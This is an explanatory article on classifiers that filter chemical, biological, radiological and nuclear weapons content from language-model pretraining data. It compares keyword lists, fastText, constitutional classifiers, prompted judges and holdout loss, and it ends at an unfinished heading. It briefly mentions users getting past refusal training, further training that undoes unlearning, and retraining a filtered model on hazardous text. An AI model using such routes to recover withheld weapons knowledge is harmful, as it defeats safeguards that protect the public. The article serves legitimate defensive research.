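# Filtering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from pretraining data: the classifiers compared

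## What a CBRN filter decides and how it is judged

Filtering pretraining data means removing chosen text from the material a language model is first trained on, so that the model does not learn what that text contains. A CBRN filter targets text that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It combines a classifier, which scores each text for how harmful it looks, with a rule for what happens to text that scores high. Developers have tried classifiers ranging from a simple keyword list to a large language model following written instructions, and these differ enormously in price and in the mistakes they make.

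A CBRN filter is applied to the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The model learns facts in the process, since it cannot predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well without absorbing some chemistry. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) already described corpora that included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a corpus of about 410 million documents for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

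Pretraining data can contain weapons knowledge without anyone adding it on purpose, because crawlers gather research papers and technical reports along with everything else, and nobody reads through the collection before training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, point out that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already on the internet. A model adds speed and context for a novice who could not easily have found the pieces and fitted them together. They cite virology papers as training text that might make a model more helpful in potentially harmful biology. In 2025 several large developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

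Most of those safeguards come after pretraining. In refusal training, developers train the finished model further until it declines harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge, and users keep finding ways to get past the refusal. In unlearning, developers train the model to lose the knowledge itself, which has proved hard to do thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undo the existing methods. One explanation, which they quote from earlier research, is that these methods only put a thin wrapper around abilities that remain intact. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies.

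Filtering removes hazardous text before training. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has nothing to uncover and must supply the knowledge from outside. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can do this by training a filtered model on hazardous text. They preferred unlearning partly because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply it after any such training. The objection is valid, but supplying the knowledge takes suitable text and some expertise, and researchers can measure how much further training it takes (the model's tamper resistance).

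### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the basic rule, which is to score every document for harmfulness and remove those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. A threshold has meaning only for its own classifier, so the values selected by Chen and colleagues (0.939) and O'Brien and colleagues (0.0105) do not show how much stricter one filter was than the other.

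Comparing filters requires measures that carry over from one filter to another. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays low if either of the two is low. The base rate is the share of harmful documents in the collection before any filtering, and it often matters more than people expect.

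In an invented example, a corpus of 400 million documents contains 400,000 harmful ones (0.1%) and 399.6 million harmless ones. A wide filter has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 8%, while a narrow filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 392,000 | 360,000 |
| Harmful documents missed | 8,000 | 40,000 |
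| Harmless documents removed | about 32 million | about 2 million |
| Share of the corpus removed | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| Precision on the corpus | 1.2% | 15% |
| F1 on the corpus | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 92% | 99% |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.951 | 0.945 |

Both filters sound good when one hears only their recall and false positive rate, and yet most of what either removes is harmless. The reason is easiest to see in odds. The corpus holds one harmful document for every 999 harmless ones. The wide filter is 12.25 times as likely to flag a harmful document as a harmless one (0.98 divided by 0.08), so among the documents it flags the proportion is 12.25 to 999, or about 1 to 82. For the narrow filter the factor is 180, and the proportion about 1 to 5.5. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

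precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

When harmful documents are very rare, a filter's precision depends mostly on its false positive rate. For half of the removed documents to be harmful at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one harmless document in a thousand.

The last two rows of the table come from a balanced test set, which has one harmful document for every harmless one, whereas the corpus has one for every 999. On the balanced set, both filters have a precision above 90%, and the wide filter has a slightly higher F1. On the corpus, the narrow filter's F1 is about eleven times the wide filter's. Only the mix of documents differs between the two, so an F1 score reported without the test set's base rate is close to uninformative about how a filter will perform on a corpus.

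Researchers still have a decent reason to build such test sets. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 100,000 randomly drawn documents to find a hundred harmful ones. Precision is fairly easy to check on the real corpus by reading a sample of what the filter flagged, but measuring recall requires finding the harmful documents it missed among the unflagged ones, which make up nearly the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. The filters' F1 ranking on these documents did not predict which filter would work best in training.

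The false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless documents in the test set, because a paper on vaccine design is harder to recognize as harmless than a page about football. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had 98% recall on two test sets, but its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other, to which they had added web pages.

These figures don't settle which of the two invented filters a developer should prefer. The wide one misses 8,000 harmful documents where the narrow one misses 40,000, but it loses 30 million harmless ones to do so. Those are unlikely to be a random slice of the web, because a classifier errs mostly on text that resembles its target, which here means ordinary biology, chemistry and physics. A random loss would hardly matter, since a developer could refill the corpus from a larger pool. Recall is also an incomplete measure of what a model can still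 learn, because it counts documents rather than facts. A fact that appears in fifty documents stays in the corpus even if the filter catches forty-nine of them. Scores on labelled documents can't show how many remaining copies are enough to teach a model that fact, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### What it costs to score a whole corpus

The classifier has to process the entire corpus, and this limits the choice of classifier about as much as accuracy does. Passing one token forward through a neural network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A classifier with p parameters therefore needs about 2pD operations for a corpus of D tokens. Training costs more per token, because after the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations again. The standard estimate for training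 a model of P parameters on D tokens is 6PD. Dividing the one by the other gives the cost of filtering as a fraction of the cost of training:

2pD / 6PD = p / (3P).

The size of the corpus cancels out of the ratio of filtering compute to training compute. For a model of 7 billion parameters, a classifier of 0.4 billion adds 0.4/21, or about 2%, to the training compute. A judge of 70 billion parameters, a large language model that decides whether each document breaks a set of written rules, adds 70/21, or over three times the training compute. Word lists and simple word-counting models add almost no compute.

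The estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. It could be too low because a judge has to process its instructions along with each document. Documents in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues average about 1,200 tokens, so instructions of similar length would double the judge's compute unless the developer stores the processed instructions and reuses them. A developer who wants to replace the removed text must also filter more than D tokens to end up with D. The estimate could be too high because real training often takes more compute than 6PD, which makes filtering a smaller addition by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3PD in their own runs, mainly because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. A developer can also train several models on the same filtered corpus, which spreads the filtering compute across them.

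The ratio shrinks as the trained model grows. For a model of 700 billion parameters, the same 70-billion judge would add about 3% to the training compute, so a large developer may be able to use a method that is impractical in an academic experiment. But Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own mid-sized model at the time, too expensive to run over the whole pretraining corpus.

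The usual way to reduce the compute is escalation, in which a lightweight first stage screens everything and passes only what it flags to a more compute-intensive second stage. If the first stage flags 8% of the tokens, the compute for the 70-billion-parameter judge falls from 333% of that needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model to about 27%, and the compute for the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier falls from 2% to under 0.2%. O'Brien and colleagues kept a two-stage filter, including the preparation of its training data, to 0.83% of their training compute. Escalation lowers recall, because the second stage can clear documents that the first flagged wrongly but cannot recover the ones it missed. Something like the wide filter is therefore appealing as a first stage, where its poor precision does little harm.

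### Dual use

These calculations assume that someone can say which documents are harmful. Much of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning that the same paper may help one group make a vaccine and another make a weapon, so there is no agreed label for a classifier to match. Bengio and colleagues list the fact that harmfulness depends on context among the basic difficulties of filtering. A classifier is given only the text, with no information about who will ask about it or why.

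To write their test, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general science, which a model should keep. The highest is information directly useful for a weapon, which they would not publish even in a test. The middle level is expert-level material that leads up to the dangerous information, and this is what they propose to remove. They deliberately target more than the dangerous information itself, because removing the material that leads up to it is meant to remove that information too.

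Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their choices inside that band are debatable. They classed research on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells, as hazardous despite its significant benefits for gene therapy, because they thought wide public access to it adds little value and could do harm. A gene therapy researcher might well weigh that differently. They did not class mainly defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, as hazardous, since a model without it would fail people with good intentions. In chemistry, they wrote test questions but chose not to try unlearning, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

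Other teams leave the problem unresolved. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not address where the boundary should be, and they take performance on the test by Li and colleagues as their target. Chen and colleagues wrote their own rules for what counts as harmful, but they call it an open question how far one can target harmful information without affecting the rest.

Precision and recall measure agreement with a definition, so they can change even when the filter does not. Suppose the developer of the wide filter decides that advanced virology belongs to the target, which reclassifies 4 million of the 32 million "harmless" documents the filter removed. Its precision rises from 1.2% to about 14%, although the filtered corpus is exactly the same. If two studies use different definitions, their figures are not comparable, and a filter can score very well against a definition that a virologist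 or a weapons inspector would reject.

One partial remedy, suggested by Li and colleagues, is to serve the restricted model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved users such as virology researchers. This takes little extra work with unlearning, because the unrestricted model already exists. A developer who filters before training would need a second training run, or would have to train a copy further on the withheld text.

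### WMDP and MMLU

Researchers test a classifier on labelled documents. To measure directly how filtering affects what a model knows, they train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, then give both the same tests. This is slow and expensive (a single run in the *Deep Ignorance* project took about five days on 128 high-end chips), which is one reason researchers compare many classifiers on documents but only a few by training models. They nearly always use one test for the knowledge that filtering should remove and another for the knowledge it should preserve. Work on unlearning, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), uses the same pair.

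The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues. Academics and technical consultants wrote its questions, each with four possible answers, at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. They cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. The test is a proxy because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Its questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed any they judged too sensitive.

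Li and colleagues could check to a limited extent whether the proxy tracks what it stands in for, using 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, but the check covered only two models and one unlearning method, and the private questions were written by the same process as the public ones.

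WMDP scores are better evidence that a filter has worked than that an unfiltered model is dangerous. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge somebody would need to build a weapon, but a high score does not show that the model could help to build one. Li and colleagues note that a knowledgeable model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps, and the person using it would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

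Guessing gives 25%, so a fall from 45% to 35% removes half of the model's score above chance. Chen and colleagues report their results on this above-chance scale. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that knows no biology could score well above 25% and look moderately well informed.

Testing a filter on WMDP can also be circular. WMDP comes with collections of papers, some of which its authors used to write the questions, and researchers train filters on those same papers. Such a filter should do well on WMDP but may do less well on hazardous knowledge that the test does not cover.

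MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test to measure what a model learned in pretraining, so they give the model at most a few worked examples and no further training. This makes MMLU suitable for evaluating filters.

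An unchanged MMLU average is weak evidence that a filter has spared the neighbouring sciences, because the average covers 57 subjects. A filter that cut a model's accuracy in virology by 30 points would lower it by only about half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested their unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, an openly available model. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Among the MMLU subjects, accuracy held up in college biology but dropped sharply in virology and computer security.

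The better studies report those sciences separately, but they differ on how to treat dual-use subjects such as virology. Li and colleagues treat MMLU's virology questions as knowledge to keep, and count the drop in accuracy on them as a fault of their method. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with what WMDP tests, so they would not record the same drop as damage.

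## The classifiers Anthropic compared and how each scores a document

Chen and colleagues built several classifiers for Anthropic's pretraining corpus before choosing one. In their August 2025 post, they refer to six methods but list five families, two of which have two versions each, for a total of seven classifiers. From least to most compute, the families are named-entity matching, fastText, a small fine-tuned language model, a prompted judge, and holdout loss, which compares losses. The last two both run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every document.

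The methods differ in which parts of a document affect its score. A name list uses only the listed names that appear in the document, fastText uses its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and a language model uses the whole text, including word order. Much of what each method catches and misses can be predicted from these differences without testing.

### Named-entity matching

A named entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a substance, an organism, an organisation or a place. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of CBRN entities that they thought called for extra caution, and scored each document by the density of those names in it:

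density = matches with the list / length of the document.

A keyword filter needs no training. Someone writes a list of strings, and a program searches each document for them. The search runs quickly on ordinary processors and is easy to spread across many of them, as O'Brien and colleagues note of their own keyword stage.

Because the number of matches is divided by document length, three matches give a density of 2% in a 150-word notice but 0.005% in a 60,000-word book. A rule that only counts matches, like the one O'Brien and colleagues use, would treat the two documents alike, and a long enough book on almost any scientific subject would eventually reach the limit. However, density can miss a short passage with many matches in a long document. If one 600-word page of the book contains 30 matches, the page has a density of 5% but the book has a density of about 0.05%, so the page would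 get through a threshold suited to whole documents. Splitting long documents into pieces before scoring would help, and would add very little computation because the method needs so little.

The names in a document are good evidence of its topic but show little about what it explains. News reports, treaties, medical advice and thrillers use the same names as technical papers, often more densely, because technical authors soon switch to abbreviations and pronouns. Exact matching also misses variant spellings and translations. Chen and colleagues meant their list to capture only a subset of specific harms, so they left it out when they compared their classifiers' accuracy.

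### fastText

fastText replaces the hand-written list with weights learned from examples. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, introduced it at Facebook as a fast baseline for sorting text into categories. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on labelled harmful and harmless documents, using single words and bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words.

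The program first breaks the document into these features. It looks up each feature in a table, A, that holds a short vector (a list of numbers) for every one, and averages the vectors. A second table, B, converts the average into one score per category, and the softmax function f turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = f(BAx).

Here x stands for the document, written as a very long list with the share of each possible feature in it. Training adjusts A and B together to minimise

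−(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(BAxₙ),

where N is the number of labelled documents and yₙ marks the correct category of document n. In plain terms, the tables change until the correct labels get high probabilities. There are far too many possible word pairs to give each its own row, so Joulin and colleagues assign them by a fixed rule to 10 million slots, and unrelated pairs occasionally have to share one.

As a simplified example, suppose a classifier separates laboratory biology from all other text, using vectors of two numbers (Joulin and colleagues used ten in their main tests). It is scoring the text "cell culture grew". In Table B, the row for laboratory biology is (2, −1) and the row for other text is (−1, 2). The values in the vectors are invented.

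| Feature | Vector in table A | Weight (biology score minus other score) |
|---|---|---|
| cell | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.4 |
| culture | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| grew | (0.0, 0.6) | −1.8 |
| cell culture | (2.4, 0.0) | 7.2 |
| culture grew | (0.0, 0.8) | −2.4 |
| Average | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |

The average vector gives biology a score of 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2 and other text a score of −0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 0. Softmax turns these scores into a 77% probability of biology. Without the two bigrams it would be 60%, because "cell" can also appear in text about phones and "culture" in text about festivals, while text that contains the pair is almost always about biology.

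The last column shows what each feature would contribute alone, and its average is again 1.2. The averages match because every step before the softmax is linear. With two categories, fastText is therefore equivalent to a long list of words with a weight for each entry, and the document's score is the average weight. Named-entity density is the same calculation with weights set by hand, 1 for the listed names and 0 for everything else. Unlike the weights in a blocklist, fastText's weights are graded and can be negative, so a word like "treaty" can count against a harmful label.

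It has the same dilution problem, though. If the three words appear in a longer passage that adds fifteen features with an average weight of −1.2, the document's average falls to −0.6 and the probability of biology to 35%. Only neighbouring pairs record word order, so a set of instructions and a warning against following them can get almost the same score.

Joulin and colleagues compared fastText with the deep neural networks of the time on eight public datasets of news, reviews and similar text, and found it about as accurate on most of them. With bigrams, fastText reached 92.5% accuracy on one news collection, where a very deep network reached 91.3%. On the harder task of predicting exact ratings from Amazon reviews, it scored 60.2% against the network's 63.0%. One pass over the larger Amazon set took fastText ten seconds on ordinary processors, while the deepest network took seven hours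 on a graphics processor. Joulin and colleagues doubted that such simple tasks were the right ones for judging deep networks. Deciding whether a paper would help someone build a weapon seems much harder than deciding whether a customer liked a product.

A trained classifier depends heavily on its examples, whatever its architecture. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of selecting training text, uses fastText to pick out high-quality pages, with hand-picked text as positive examples and ordinary web pages as negative ones. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) argues that many of the negative labels are wrong, because plenty of web pages are well written. This is a small problem for CBRN content, since hardly any random web page is hazardous. But random pages are still bad negative examples, because they look so unlike technical papers that a classifier can separate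 the two groups by learning to recognise science.

A classifier that does well on its test set can fail on a corpus that differs from its training text. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained several classifiers on tweets to detect abusive and harmful content. On held-out tweets, fastText scored an F1 of 0.89 and DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored 0.91. But fastText flagged 74.8% of a one-gigabyte sample of web pages and DistilBERT flagged 78.7%, although the collection's own labels marked only 23 documents as harmful. Retraining fastText on web pages lowered its share only to 65.4%. The neural model did no better than fastText on web pages, which suggests that a developer with limited effort to spend should put much of it into the training examples.

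### The fine-tuned constitutional classifier

Labelled examples of CBRN content are hard to obtain because few people are qualified to label it and nobody wants to keep a large collection of it. For their fine-tuned classifier, Chen and colleagues cite a method that generates the examples from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* to block dangerous requests to a finished chatbot and dangerous answers from it, not to filter pretraining data.

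The rules form a constitution with a harmful side and a harmless side. In the example Sharma and colleagues published, the harmful side covers obtaining, producing and delivering chemical weapons. The harmless side includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because the classifier is meant to recognise chemical weapons, not wrongdoing in general.

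A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse, then writes requests and answers for every harmful and harmless category. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labelled as harmful would teach the classifier to flag harmless text. Sharma and colleagues paraphrase and translate the examples to produce more of them, add a pool of ordinary harmless text, and train a language model on the result to act as the classifier. The classifier doesn't need the constitution as input because its training examples already reflect the rules.

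Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of getting a score from the model. The first wraps the text in a template that stops just before the verdict, so that the model's prediction of the next token determines whether the text counts as harmful. The second adds a linear layer to the network, which converts the model's internal state into a probability after each token. Predicting the next token worked better, probably because the model was pretrained on that task. They still used the linear layer for the chatbot's answers, because that system has to be able to stop an answer halfway through a sentence, whereas a document filter can wait until the end of the text.

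Adding examples generated from the harmless side of the constitution to the pool of ordinary text improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch harmful text because a developer sets the threshold so that most harmless text passes. If the classifier gives innocent chemistry high scores, the threshold has to rise, and more harmful text passes too. The researchers also got better results by starting from a model fresh out of pretraining than from a finished chat model, whose safety training had already trained it to apply a broader definition of harm than the constitution's.

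The most worrying result for a pretraining filter is that the classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' lack of scientific understanding, and larger classifiers did make fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. These classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time, and the classifier Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for documents was much smaller. The percentages don't transfer to pretraining filters because they depend on thresholds chosen for chatbot conversations. But a pretraining corpus contains a lot of graduate-level chemistry, which a developer would want a CBRN filter to sort correctly.

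Anthropic has since developed the chatbot version further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) covers two-stage classifiers and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

### The prompted judge

Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a CBRN constitution with each document and asked it to flag content that violated the rules. They also tried a second version whose constitution focused on a different aspect of CBRN. A model used as a judge in this way needs no training examples, and changing its rules takes a few minutes of editing, whereas changing a fine-tuned classifier takes new examples and another round of training.

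Sharma and colleagues published prompts of this kind, which they used for comparison with their trained classifiers. The prompts define what counts as harmful and note that it may be disguised. They also instruct the model not to flag too much, so a conversation about a cake recipe should pass unless something about it is strange. Anything unintelligible must be flagged, which is sensible for a chatbot under attack but would be an odd rule for a web crawl, which is full of broken pages and garbled text. A developer who moves a prompt from one setting to the other has to reconsider the effect of each sentence. A yes-or-no answer leaves no threshold to adjust, so it is useful to record the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

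A large model used as a judge can draw on its own knowledge of science. It can work out that a paper describes a vaccine trial even if no rule mentions vaccines. But it may not apply the rules as intended. In the chatbot setting, Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku withstood attacks better than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples. Adding examples improved the judge but made its input longer. Fine-tuning may have worked better because the boundary between permitted and forbidden science is hard to put into words, and thousands of labelled cases convey it better than a page of rules. The result may not carry over to scientific papers, however, because the test consisted largely of disguised requests and scientists rarely disguise their subject.

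### Holdout loss

The remaining family asks for no verdict from a model. It measures how well two models predict the document. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and its loss on a document x of T tokens is the average

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

A low loss means that the text was easy to predict. Chen and colleagues compared a base model with what they call a canary model, which specialises in harmful CBRN content, and flagged documents that the canary predicted much better. Written as a formula, the score is

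S(x) = L_base(x) − L_canary(x).

They state the rule in terms of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. Three invented documents show why the base model is needed.

| Document | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, canary | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper | 12 | 8 | 0.41 |
| Standard legal notice | 4 | 4.1 | −0.02 |
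| Modern poem | 40 | 42 | −0.05 |

The legal notice would rank as the most suspicious of the three on the canary's perplexity alone, only because it is repetitive. The subtraction corrects for this by removing the part of the loss that comes from a text being easy or hard for any model.

Bayes' rule gives the score a more exact meaning. If the canary were a perfect model of harmful text and the base a perfect model of the corpus, then

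T · S(x) = log [ P(harmful | x) / P(harmful) ].

With perfect models, the total difference would show by what factor the text makes harmfulness more likely than the base rate. But real models make small errors that add up to enormous factors over a long document, so averaging over tokens is safer, even though the average can't be interpreted this way.

The idea comes from *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), which had the opposite aim of choosing the most useful examples to train image and text classifiers faster. Each example's score was the current model's loss on it minus the loss of a small model trained on held-out data (the "holdout loss"). A high score marks an example that is learnable but that the current model has not yet learned. On a million web images of clothing, this method cut training steps by a factor of 18.

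Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, applied the approach to pretraining text. They fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on a sample of the text they wanted more of, then kept the web pages that the copy predicted better than the original did. With books as the target, a model trained on their selection matched one trained on 25 times as much randomly chosen text. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same score but remove the documents most like the target.

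Anthropic built one version of the canary by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents. It built the other by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model, which makes the model better at predicting similar text. Prompting avoids a training run, but the examples take up space in every input.

Both versions probably share a weakness. A canary trained on hazardous papers learns how papers are written, including their abstracts, citations and methods sections, as well as the hazardous subject, so it should improve somewhat on any paper from a neighbouring field. A developer could counter this by replacing the base with a copy trained on harmless papers in similar fields, so that the shared style cancels out. The fine-tuned canary also has to be kept secure, because it is made to be good at hazardous text.

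Jansen and colleagues' search for adult and harmful web pages offers some evidence that the basic idea works. After their ordinary classifiers failed, they trained a simple word-sequence model on adult pages alone and flagged the pages it predicted well, without a base model for comparison. It flagged between 0.5% and 1% of the same gigabyte, depending on the threshold, and reached an F1 between 0.94 and 0.99 on test documents. A single model would work much less well for hazardous biology, because hazardous biology shares nearly all of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, while adult pages have their own vocabulary.

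### What the cheaper methods give up

Chen and colleagues rank string matching as the method that uses the least compute. fastText comes next, using orders of magnitude less than their small fine-tuned model. The small model in turn uses much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they ran it over the whole corpus. They do not compare the compute used by the two Sonnet methods, but holdout loss should use about twice as much as a judge with short or stored instructions, since every token has to pass through two models.

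Holdout loss does not have to rank last. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a pair of models with 150 million parameters to choose text for one with 1.2 billion, and Mindermann and colleagues found a small model useful even though it was only 62% accurate on the clothing images. A pair of small models might well have used little enough compute to be practical for Anthropic's corpus. It is less clear whether they would have learned enough chemistry to tell hazardous papers from ordinary ones.

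Published timings differ widely on how much faster fastText is than a neural classifier. On their gigabyte of web text, Jansen and colleagues needed 42 seconds with fastText and 23,529 seconds, about six and a half hours, with DistilBERT, which is more than 500 times as long. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a classifier based on a language model would take about 6,000 hours to score 15 trillion tokens on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. fastText would take 1,000 hours, a sixth as long, on much cheaper hardware: a single machine with 80 ordinary processors. Even 6,000 hours is manageable. Wang and colleagues estimate that training a model of one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 1,200 hours, so scoring a corpus 150 times that size takes as many hours as five such training runs.

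The most direct test of whether a small neural classifier does better than fastText comes from Marin, an open project that develops language models in public. Its experiment log *Fasttext vs BERT* compares a fastText bigram model with a fine-tuned BERT, the small language model from which DistilBERT derives. The aim was to find high-quality text, not hazardous text. Both classifiers learned from the same examples, with MMLU questions as positives and pages from the DataComp-LM pool as negatives. Each then scored a large collection of web pages, and the experimenters trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the top 10% or 20% of each ranking.

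The model trained on BERT's top 20% generally performed best. On Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from many sources, it beat the model trained on fastText's top 20% by about 0.015 bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average amount of information the model lacks to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. According to the log, the difference is significant, and anyone with enough compute to run BERT over the web has no real reason to use fastText. The stricter selections did worse for both classifiers because, according to the log, the starting pool was too small.

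Other projects have found less of a difference. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), text chosen by a fastText classifier led to an average benchmark score of 51.37%, and text chosen by a BERT classifier led to 51.28%. However, the two classifiers had learned from different examples, so the scores are weak evidence about the architectures. *GneissWeb* (2025) cites earlier work in which fastText, trained on carefully selected data, beat asking a large language model whether each document is helpful. Wang and colleagues likewise found that improvements came mainly from the choice of examples. Marin's comparison is cleaner because it kept the examples the same, and it supports a modest advantage for BERT.

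None of these experiments tested CBRN content, and they may understate how much worse fastText would do on it than a neural classifier. A word-based classifier captures quality well because quality shows in vocabulary and phrasing. Hazard depends more on what a text explains and in how much detail, which can differ completely between two papers with the same vocabulary. Selecting the best fifth of the web also tolerates many errors in the middle of the ranking, whereas a CBRN filter has to find a small fraction of a percent of the data. However, a neural classifier's extra capacity helps only if its training examples contain the relevant distinction.

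### Five harmless documents

The following fictional documents illustrate how the classifiers differ. All of them are harmless, so a perfect filter would keep them. The verdicts are inferred from how each method works, not taken from any test.

The first document is a 200-word public-health notice that names a rare infection five times. The second is a 9,000-word virology review of how a family of viruses copies itself inside cells, with 45 matches on the name list. The third is a 5,000-word history of arms control with 100 matches. The fourth is a children's page that explains in everyday words why sick people stay at home. The fifth is a paper in Portuguese on a vaccine trial in cattle. This example assumes that the name list is in English, except for scientific names, and that its threshold is a density of 1%.

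| Document | Name density | fastText | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted judge | Holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health notice | flag | uncertain | keep | keep | keep |
| Virology review | keep | flag | uncertain | depends on the rules | flag |
| History of arms control | flag | uncertain | keep | keep | keep |
| Page for children | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Portuguese paper | probably keep | unpredictable | uncertain | keep | keep |

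The name list wrongly removes the notice and the history, which have densities of 2.5% and 2% but no technical content. It keeps the review, which a specialist would want to look at, because its density is only 0.5%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the review would remove even more news and history.

The fastText scores for the notice and the history depend on the training examples. If the harmless examples included similar texts, words such as "doctor" and "symptoms", or "delegation" and "treaty", pull the average down. If they were random web pages, nothing offsets the names. Any of the language models should classify both documents more easily, because the first paragraph makes it clear that the notice gives advice and the history recounts negotiations. Holdout loss should be low for both, because a canary trained on technical papers has no advantage in predicting text like this.

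The virology review is hard for every method except the name list. Almost all its vocabulary also appears in hazardous papers, so fastText probably flags it. Holdout loss has the same problem with vocabulary, and another with style. The fine-tuned classifier could flag it or pass it, as the false alarms on graduate-level chemistry suggest. A judge is the most likely to interpret the paper correctly, but its verdict then depends on the constitution. The review would be removed if the rules target advanced virology in general, but not if they target practical help with weapons.

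Every method keeps the page for children, but not for equally reliable reasons. A judge keeps it because of its content. The name list and fastText keep it because it contains no suspicious words, so they would also keep any other text in everyday language, whatever it described.

How well each classifier scores the Portuguese paper depends mostly on its training data. The name list matches only scientific names, which are the same in every language, and a cattle trial may contain few of the names listed. An English fastText model has learned no useful vectors for most of the words, so its score depends on the text it recognises, such as an English abstract or a few Latin names, and could be almost anything. A small fine-tuned classifier may work if its training examples included translations, as those of Sharma and colleagues did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can process the Portuguese directly. A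 canary trained on English documents should gain little on any Portuguese text, which is the right result for this harmless paper but would be the wrong one for a hazardous paper. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) selects high-quality text in many languages using fastText classifiers with pairs of words, or sequences of four for Chinese, and also describes a method based on a multilingual language model. Doing the same for a CBRN filter would require labelled hazardous examples in each language, or good translations of the English ones.

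## Which of Anthropic's classifiers worked when models were trained

Chen and colleagues first scored their classifiers on labelled documents, then trained models on the text that remained after some of the filters and measured the models' knowledge. The prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a constitution, did best on the labelled documents, but the filter that included it did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of CBRN subjects.

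### The labelled documents

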